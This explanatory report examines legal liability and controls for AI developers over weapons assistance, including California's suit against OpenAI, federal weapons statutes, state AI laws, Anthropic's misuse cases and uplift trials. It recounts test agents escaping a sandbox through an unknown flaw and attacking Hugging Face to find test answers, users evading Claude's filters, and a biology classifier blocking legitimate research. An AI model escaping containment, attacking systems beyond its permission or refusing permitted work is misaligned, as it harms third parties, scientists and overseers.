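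International agreement could solve part of this problem. About forty countries already coordinate their controls on biological and chemical items through the informal Australia Group, and they could add particular AI models or services to its lists. China and Russia are not members, and the group cannot punish a country that ignores the lists, but a shared list would at least give allies a say before a model was withdrawn.

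In the United States, the obvious remedy is a statute. Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also holds, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". To be useful against weapon design, a law written mainly with hacking in mind would also need a test for dangerous biological and chemical help, alongside the classified cyber tests.

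## What developers risk in court

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The case does not concern weapons, and no court appears to have held an AI developer liable for helping someone make one. But it could show how courts treat a developer that had good reason to expect its models to cause harm. Victims of a weapon designed with a model's help would rely heavily on the argument that the developer had such reason.

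### California's suit against OpenAI

Before the break-in, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from launching cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The sandbox's only link to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and attacked Hugging Face because it might hold the answers to their test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

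Bonta relies on two broad laws that long predate modern AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising that it ran such tests under strict control. The other claim is public nuisance, or interference with a right that a whole community shares. The state argues that everyone who depends on internet-connected computers must bear the danger of OpenAI's experiments and pay for protection against them.

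The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. Xinhua reports that OpenAI has since told Bonta's office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

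Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop these practices and remove the danger. He also wants restitution, any profits that came from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $400,000. But judges have a lot of freedom in how they count violations. In a case about misleading marketing of surgical mesh, California judges counted more than 200,000 communications as separate violations, and Johnson & Johnson owed $302 million.

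A court order could cost OpenAI more than the penalties, for instance if the company had to prove that its test environment was secure before each risky experiment. Others have asked for much harsher orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, 2026). On 12 November, a coalition of advocacy groups sued five AI companies to halt further development (LAist, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). A judge may well hesitate to impose a pause that no legislature has voted for.

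Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. Arguing that every lab has identified the challenge could backfire, because it makes the danger easier to call foreseeable.

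OpenAI could argue more persuasively that the attack injured one company rather than the public, that OpenAI believed its own safety statements, and that legislators should decide how developers test their models. Courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance law applies. California's courts applied it to former makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to apply it to a company that made opioids.

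The case has barely begun, and there is no sign yet of a ruling on the merits. A week after filing it, Bonta repeated in a newsletter that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). If the state wins, a plaintiff in a later weapons case could similarly argue that a developer had notice of the danger from its own test results. However, a trial court's decision would not bind other courts, and a settlement would leave the legal question open. A weapons case would also differ in an important way, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without a human attacker, whereas a weapon normally requires a user who decides to commit a crime.

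The suit may be more useful for getting evidence. Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, and the state complains that it has received little except blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, calls this an accusation of obstruction. Now that the state has sued, a judge can order OpenAI to hand over internal records and let the state question its staff under oath. The Biological Weapons Convention gives nobody that power over a developer.

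### Crimes that cover help with weapons

Prosecutors would not need a new law on AI to charge a developer that knowingly helped someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Several American federal crimes could fit:

- Biological weapons (18 U.S.C. 175): it is a crime to knowingly develop, make or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to knowingly assist "a foreign state or any organization" to do so. The maximum sentence is life.
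- Chemical weapons (18 U.S.C. 229): the ban on knowingly assisting others covers help to "any person". If someone dies, the sentence can be life imprisonment or death.
- Instruction (18 U.S.C. 842(p)): nobody may distribute information on making a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that it serve a violent federal crime, or give it to a person they know intends such a crime. The maximum is 20 years.
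- Material support for terrorism (18 U.S.C. 2339A and 2339B): support includes services and expert advice. Section 2339A covers help that the giver knows or intends will serve a listed crime, including the two weapons offences above. Section 2339B covers support to a foreign organisation that the government has designated as terrorist.

The biological offence's wording on assistance does not cover helping a lone individual, the attacker many people worry about with chat models. Prosecutors could instead use the general law on aiding and abetting, which treats an accomplice like the person who committed the crime. But that law requires more than knowledge. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that an accomplice must intend to help the crime succeed, and that taking an active part with full advance knowledge of the crime can show that intent.

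The chemical offence, section 229, also has a limit. Prosecutors used it to charge Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had put irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and door knob of her husband's lover. The lover burned her thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court reversed Bond's conviction because it did not think Congress had meant to turn every local assault with a chemical into a weapons case. Section 229 would clearly still apply to a nerve agent.

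Section 50 of Britain's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 makes it a crime to help or incite a foreigner to make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon outside the United Kingdom. The maximum sentence is life in prison. The law applies to anyone who gives the help from Britain, and to British people and companies wherever they are. Google DeepMind's staff in London would therefore have to obey it, but a Californian company that runs its model in California probably would not.

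### A user who makes a nerve agent

Suppose a man in Ohio spends several weeks using a Californian company's chat model to work out how to make a nerve agent. He lies about his purpose at first but later stops. He makes a small amount, and the police arrest him before he can use it.

The man has committed the chemical weapons offence. The model's answers were assistance in the ordinary sense, and the words "in any way" make it hard for the company to argue that the help was too minor to count. The prosecution would have more difficulty proving that the company assisted him knowingly. Under federal law, a company is generally guilty of what its employees do as part of their jobs, if they act at least partly for its benefit. The model is not an employee, and no court appears to have treated what could be inferred from a conversation with a model as something its developer knew. The company's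 guilt therefore depends on whether its employees knowingly assisted him.

If nobody at the company read the conversations, the prosecution would probably fail. The managers surely knew that some customers would ask about poisons, but they would not have known about this one. In two civil cases, the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments that general knowledge is enough. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), it held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely because they knew the group used their services. In 2025 it threw out Mexico's claim that American gunmakers had aided trafficking by failing to cut off dealers who sold to criminals. Both rulings were unanimous, and the second relied on the criminal law of aiding and abetting.

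The case is much stronger if the company's monitoring system flagged the account and an employee read enough to understand the plan, but left the account open to keep a paying customer. The employee then knew what the man was doing, the company gained from it, and either could have stopped the help that followed. Knowledge is enough for the chemical offence, but for aiding and abetting the prosecution would also have to persuade the jury that continuing the service showed an intent to help. An overworked reviewer who misread the conversation would have been careless, but would not have had the knowledge that both crimes require.

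Suppose that testers had warned a senior executive before release that the model gave useful advice about nerve agents, and she released it anyway to beat a competitor. Her conduct looks worse than the reviewer's, but it fits the crime less well because she knew only that the model could help a poisoner and had never heard of the man in Ohio. A jury might call that reckless, but the federal weapons offences require more than recklessness.

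Prosecutors could try to show wilful blindness, which counts as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind only if they believe that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. An executive who ordered staff to stop reading flagged conversations because she expected to find weapons work in them would be in real danger of conviction. One who read the testers' warning and thought they were exaggerating would be much safer. American courts sometimes convict managers for violations they merely failed to prevent, but mainly under food, drug and similar public-health laws that do not require knowledge.

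Terrorism law could make the prosecution's job easier. If the man belonged to a designated organisation and was working under its direction, prosecutors would not have to prove that the reviewer knew about a weapon, only that the reviewer provided the service knowing it was going to that organisation. A developer therefore takes a bigger legal risk by failing to act on a credible report that Islamic State is using its product than by failing to act on vague questions about chemistry.

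If people died, state prosecutors could also consider involuntary manslaughter, which does not require knowledge of a particular plan. In 2020 the California power company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its neglected equipment started a wildfire. The fine was about $3.5 million, and prosecutors charged no executives. A chat model's developer could argue that its case is different because a poisoning involves a murderer who decided to kill, whereas PG&E's equipment started the fire directly.

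A Florida case may test some of this. In April 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI is responsible for a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. He said ChatGPT had advised the gunman on which ammunition went with which gun and when the campus would be busy, according to FOX 13 Tampa Bay. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said in his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. Florida law treats anyone who aids or counsels a crime as a principal.

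That comparison does not address the hard question of whether anyone at OpenAI knew. Fortune (2026) reports that Uthmeier's office subpoenaed the company's policies and training materials on threats of violence, and that OpenAI denied responsibility and said it had shared information with the police. The office does not appear to have charged OpenAI. WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports that Uthmeier said in September he would push for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid crimes. This suggests he doubts how well the present law fits. The case also concerns advice on using an ordinary gun, not help with designing a weapon.

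### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Criminal law mostly does not cover careless developers. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to prepare for the risk that their models will help with CBRN weapons, even if no one has used them that way.

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". This includes the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. Information already publicly available in much the same form does not count.

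A large developer must follow its own plan and publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks have protection from retaliation. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, that is much less than the maximum European fine.

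SB 53 does not prohibit developers from releasing a model that could help with a weapon. A company could comply by honestly disclosing that its model gives substantial help with pathogens and explaining why it accepts the risk. The law's reporting duty covers only deaths and injuries from an escaped model or stolen weights, harm on a catastrophic scale, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. KQED found that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in under this law. A user who poisoned ten people with a model's help would probably not trigger the duty, because the law's threshold for catastrophic harm is 50 casualties.

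New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so developers cannot yet be penalised under it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, including in how it defines catastrophic risk. New York will be stricter in some respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and the maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

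The version that New York's legislature originally passed went much further, prohibiting large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including through the creation of a CBRN weapon. The amendments removed this rule. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained a similar one. These bills were the closest either state came to banning the release of models that could help design weapons, and both times the governor's objections prevailed after the industry lobbied hard.

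California already limits who may receive computer files that tell a 3D printer or milling machine how to make a gun. The California Attorney General's Office has sued the Gatalog Foundation, a Florida company, seeking an injunction and penalties (*Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). A chat model that wrote such a file for an unlicensed customer might also fall under the law, though nobody seems to have tested this. Like the EU's ban on nudification apps, this approach would be hard to extend to biology, where dangerous material is harder to recognise.

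Congress could override these state laws. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress or a court removes it. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), a broad federal AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was before Congress in November 2026 but had not passed.

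### Suits by victims

The victims of an attack could sue a developer even if nobody at the company had committed a crime. They would only have to show that their case was more likely true than not, and they would not usually have to prove what the developer knew. In a negligence claim, they would argue that the company owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused their injuries. An executive who ignored the testers' warning would face much greater legal risk in a civil case than in a criminal one.

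Product liability can be easier still for victims, since some forms do not require proof of carelessness. They would claim that the model was defectively designed, perhaps because it lacked a filter that competitors used. The developer would respond that a chat model is a service rather than a product, or that its answers are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

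Victims would find it harder to prove that the developer caused the attack. They would have to show that the model's help made a real difference, which is a version of the uplift question. If the attacker was a trained chemist with the right textbooks, the developer could argue that the attack would have happened anyway. The conversation records might settle this by showing where the attacker got stuck and whether the model got him past the obstacle. But a developer that keeps few records might escape liability for lack of evidence.

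The company would also blame the attacker. Courts often hold that someone else's deliberate crime breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the injury. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, victims sued makers of the fertiliser used in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1998, partly because the makers could not reasonably have foreseen the bombing. Fertiliser is a clear example of a dual-use product, so the ruling is a useful precedent for AI developers.

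The exception is a crime that the defendant should have expected and guarded against. In 2003 a federal judge in New York let victims of the 11 September 2001 attacks proceed with claims against the airlines and Boeing, because a hijacking was a foreseeable risk even though nobody had foreseen that particular plot. An AI developer would struggle to call a biological attack unforeseeable if it had published a report about that danger and sold the model with filters against it. It would have a better defence if it could show that nobody knew how to make better filters.

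Publishing instructions for a crime can also create liability. In 1983 Paladin Press published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and a man followed it closely when he murdered three people in Maryland in 1993. A federal appeals court let the victims' families sue in 1997, and the publisher's insurer settled for several million dollars. But Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. Large AI developers are unlikely to concede this, and nearly all of them tell users not to make weapons.

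Current lawsuits raise the same points about other kinds of violence. Reese Gourley, a survivor of the Florida shooting, is suing OpenAI (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). In California, a woman alleges that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*). Such knowledge could make a general risk specific and foreseeable. Florida's civil suit of June 2026, which is separate from its criminal investigation, names Sam Altman personally as well as the company. Its claims include negligence and strict liability, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026).

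### Who would pay

A biological attack could cause more damage than any developer could pay for, and insurance would probably not cover much of the rest. Many business policies exclude biological, chemical and nuclear losses. California law bars insurers from covering harm that the insured person wilfully caused, and policies usually exclude fines. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to use new standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. By comparison, Anthropic had agreed a month earlier to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

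Insurance could still make developers more careful. An insurer that would have to pay for an attack has a reason to examine the safeguards first and charge careless companies more. American nuclear power companies have long had to carry private insurance and contribute to a common fund after a serious accident. In return, the law limits their liability. Legislators could require something similar of the largest AI developers. Insurers have decades of experience with reactors, but they would have to guess at the first premiums for AI developers because they have no experience with AI-assisted pandemics.

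The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another solution in 2024. A company that could never pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent one, so Weil wants courts to add punitive damages in smaller cases where something much worse could easily have happened. The Hugging Face incident might be such a case. This would directly address the problem of bankruptcy, but a jury would have to estimate the cost of a disaster that did not occur, and its estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

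### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court can try an AI executive but not an AI company, because Article 25 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, limits it to trying individuals. France proposed including companies when governments negotiated the treaty in 1998, but many legal systems did not then recognise corporate crime. The court is meant to step in only when national courts cannot or will not act. If a country's law did not allow it to prosecute companies, it would have looked unable or unwilling to act in every such case, even if it had done nothing wrong.

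The crimes the court can try also concern the use of weapons rather than their design. Using poison or poisonous gas in an armed conflict is a war crime, and a 2017 amendment added the use of biological weapons for the states that accept it. A terrorist attack in peacetime could be one of these crimes only if it were part of something larger, such as a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. A developer's executive could therefore face trial as an accomplice after an attack, but not for helping with a weapon that nobody used.

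The rule on accomplices is also strict. A person who aids a crime must do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it, so an executive who did not care how a customer used the model would probably not count as an accomplice. A separate rule covers people who knowingly contribute to a crime by a group, and would fit managers who kept serving an army that they knew was planning a gas attack. Arresting them would be difficult, because the United States, China and Russia are not members of the court, and Washington has imposed sanctions on its judges.

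National and military courts have convicted suppliers of poison gas and its ingredients. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg sentenced Bruno Tesch and Karl Weinbacher to death. They ran a company that supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz, and the prosecution proved that they knew what the camp was doing with it. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government a chemical that it turned into mustard gas. The judges acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the prosecution had not proved that he knew of any plan to destroy the Kurds.

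## What AI companies forbid and block themselves

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had stopped several scientists from using its Claude models for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. It banned their accounts for breaking its own terms, which it could do without a court order. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five such cases, and the company knows of no earlier public disclosure of this kind by a private firm.

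The first case began in May, when an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affected how it spreads and evades immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform's developers later made it send other companies' models the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and told government authorities and the other AI developers affected, but the operator was back within days.

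The other four cases were less dramatic:

- Bird flu: a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how the virus adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models confined the work to two weak ones, and Anthropic judged that they gave mainly clerical help.
- Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox: a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus.
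- Venoms: a researcher in a state-supported programme built a catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them, with painkillers among the stated goals.
- Toxins: a researcher who was redesigning toxins for a national programme told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports.

In the last two cases, Anthropic banned the users for connecting from countries it does not serve, which was much easier to establish than the molecules' purpose. Anthropic specifically mentions telling governments only in the chikungunya case, but says of the report as a whole that it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

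Anthropic does not assert that any of the five intended harm. A study of how bird flu adapts to mammals could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain early, or help someone create one. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, on the chikungunya case: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." The scientists may not know either. Most of the researchers at the Soviet Union's Biopreparat thought their work was basic or defensive. Hiding one's location is also weak evidence of intent to harm, because a scientist in a blocked country has to do that to use Claude at all.

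Andrew Weber, a former American assistant secretary of defense who read the report before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. His claim goes further than Anthropic's own findings. The company reasonably withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries, because naming them could endanger innocent people. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Weber is right and have to rely on the company's account.

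The report also covers six cases involving conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen, which Volz identifies from the context as the Houthi militia, used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic's terms cover an ordinary rocket like this one, although Resolution 1540 would not.

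### What the companies' rules forbid

A usage policy is part of the contract between a company and its customers. It binds only people who accept it, and the usual penalty for breaking it is losing an account. But a company can forbid much more than governments could agree on. Anthropic's policy prohibits the design and development of weapons in general, including conventional weapons that most governments buy.

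OpenAI's policies, as revised in October 2025, similarly bar the use of its services to develop, procure or use conventional or CBRN weapons. Google's policy for its generative AI products relies more on existing law. It forbids content that facilitates terrorism or illegal activity, such as instructions for making illegal or regulated substances. In February 2025, Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to pursue AI for weapons.

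The Chinese developer DeepSeek has also loosened its licence terms. The licence for its V3 model of December 2024 prohibited military use "in any way". A month later, it released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which places no limits on what people use the model for.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also published thresholds for dangerous biological capability, and promise stronger precautions when a model reaches them. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare the wording:

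- Anthropic's lower threshold is a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns help to expert teams with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.
- OpenAI's "High" level is meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the engineering itself.
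- Google DeepMind has a single level, which a model reaches if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional harm "at severe scale".

DeepSeek does not appear to have published a comparable threshold.

Anthropic and OpenAI have treated models as past a threshold without waiting for proof. Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as past its lower threshold in May 2025, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High although it said it had no definitive evidence. Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and concluded that it had not reached the threshold. Crossing a threshold mostly means that the company must apply safeguards. OpenAI, for example, promises to have sufficient protection against misuse before it releases a model at the High level.

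Companies can weaken these promises. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy no longer specifies in advance which test results would cross a threshold, and instead calls for "a compelling argument" that the risk has not risen significantly. OpenAI takes account of what other developers have already released, so a careless competitor could lead OpenAI to lower its own standards. California's SB 53 gives the promises some legal force by requiring large developers to follow the safety plans they publish, but a company can still rewrite its plan.

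### How the safeguards work, and what they cost scientists

Developers use several safeguards together because each one misses some misuse. They train models to refuse some requests. Users sometimes get around this training, so a separate and usually smaller AI system, called a classifier, checks questions and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Both safeguards can fail when someone spreads a project over many conversations that look harmless on their own. Developers can catch this by monitoring an account's activity over weeks, and investigators can then close that account and related ones.

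Identity checks help when a company cannot tell from the text alone whether a request is legitimate, since it can be more confident about a known drug laboratory than about an anonymous account. Anthropic concluded from its venom and toxin cases that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users. It also wants to retain at least some data, because it cannot investigate conversations it never stored.

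Much of the burden of these restrictions falls on scientists. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the classifier blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers. In August the company retrained the classifier, which reduced these interruptions by about 85% in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable could then explain a patient's lab results, but it still would not handle virology, toxicology or molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that these remaining limits made Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

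Researchers can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers several models with looser biological safeguards. Anthropic has also been working with the US government on an access programme for life scientists who want to use its strongest models. A large university should find it fairly easy to prove that it is legitimate, but an independent researcher may not. A laboratory in a country that Anthropic does not serve cannot lawfully use the models at all, even to develop a vaccine. Governments that already complain about restrictions on peaceful biology under the Biological Weapons Convention will probably object to this one too.

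### What the trials of uplift found

Whether these costs are worthwhile depends on how much the models would help an attacker. The best evidence comes from controlled trials that compare novices using AI with novices who have only the internet.

The largest laboratory trial took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use AI, namely the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

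Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), but that difference could have been due to chance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

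This is only partly reassuring. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also gave participants a stocked laboratory, so it provides little evidence about whether a novice could set one up.

Novices gain much more from AI when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better still, so the novices were probably not getting the most out of them. About 90% of participants reported little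 difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as METR (2026), a group that tests AI models, notes. Yet few of the novices who had access to o3 in the laboratory could finish the work. The two results are compatible because a model is much worse at teaching someone manual skills than at telling them what to do.

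*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which 527 non-experts wrote attack plans, with or without help from an unreleased model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. The researchers decided beforehand to count uplift only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of the grading scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they improved an old one. Only radiological plans met this threshold, and biology showed the least uplift. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and the threshold was no longer met in repeat tests. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are expert guesses about what would work.

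Newer models could produce different results. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, but in August 2026 Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift" and outperform experts on some complex biological tasks. No laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models appears to have been published. *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November, describes a small trial that compared the new Beam model with China's Kimi K3, but the trial involved no laboratory work and its results were not statistically significant.

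Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology could gain more, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. It also cites a claim, from a critique of the laboratory trial, that hands-on skill is a smaller barrier than people assume. A trial with biology graduates and current models would be more informative than another with beginners, but harder to justify publishing in full.

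### Why a legal ban needs a threshold

A law against helping with weapon design has to define how much help is illegal. A ban on any help would make it illegal for a developer to explain how cells divide, but prosecutors might never prove a case under a ban on only decisive help. Legislators cannot yet determine from the trials where to draw the line between these extremes.

Suppose a law banned any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task. Hong and colleagues' best estimate, 1.4 times, is below that threshold, but the upper end of their range is above it. Their study ran for eight weeks with 153 participants, yet a court could not tell with confidence from its results whether the models were legal. By the time the researchers published in February 2026, developers had also released newer models.

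Developers also have not agreed on what to compare a model with. OpenAI's threshold uses the tools of 2021, Amazon's study used today's internet search, and Beam's developer compared Beam with a competing model. The same model could cross the threshold under OpenAI's comparison but not under the other two. Comparing one model with another is the most worrying approach, because if each model is only slightly more helpful than the one before it, the total help can keep rising without any developer crossing a threshold.

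Anterola and colleagues propose to compare thresholds by the harm that a model would be expected to cause. They multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the casualties from a success:

Risk = N × P × H

The chance of success, P, is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. In a made-up example, a novice has a 20% chance of planning an attack properly and then a 1% chance of producing the weapon, so P is 0.2%. A model that makes good planning four times as likely raises P to 0.8%. With ten attempts a year, that means roughly one additional successful attack every 17 years. Legislators might tolerate that increase for attacks that kill three people but not for attacks that kill a million.

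So even a precise figure for uplift on one task would not settle the matter. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biology, they found the evidence too thin to support a numerical minimum standard. Researchers have done the least testing on the later stages of an attack, where failure may be most likely. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. This rough estimate is useful, but it would be a poor basis for sentencing someone to prison.

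The companies have trouble applying their own wording. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes its lower threshold. It added that "many models already" give significant help of the kind its higher threshold describes, if that threshold is read literally, and that it would probably revise the text. A company that is unsure can add safeguards as a precaution, but a criminal court cannot convict if it is unsure whether a model passed a threshold. A regulator can require testing and reasonable safeguards, as the EU's AI Act does, without first proving a particular amount of uplift. Legislators could also give an expert body the power to set a threshold and update it as better trials are completed.

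### The Defense Department's blacklisting of Anthropic

A company's own limits can also get it into trouble with a government that dislikes them. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

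The talks failed, and in February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The government designated the company a supply chain risk, which kept its products out of military work, including work by other contractors. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Defense Department had relied on two separate legal powers.

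The courts disagreed, although they were considering different laws. In August a federal judge in California found one designation unlawful and called it retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks that the department considered necessary and authorised by its contract. The department can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

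The department reasonably argues that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to use lawful weapons. On that basis, it could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. The designation went further and also barred other companies from using Claude in their work for the military. A smaller developer that depended on such customers might have given in.

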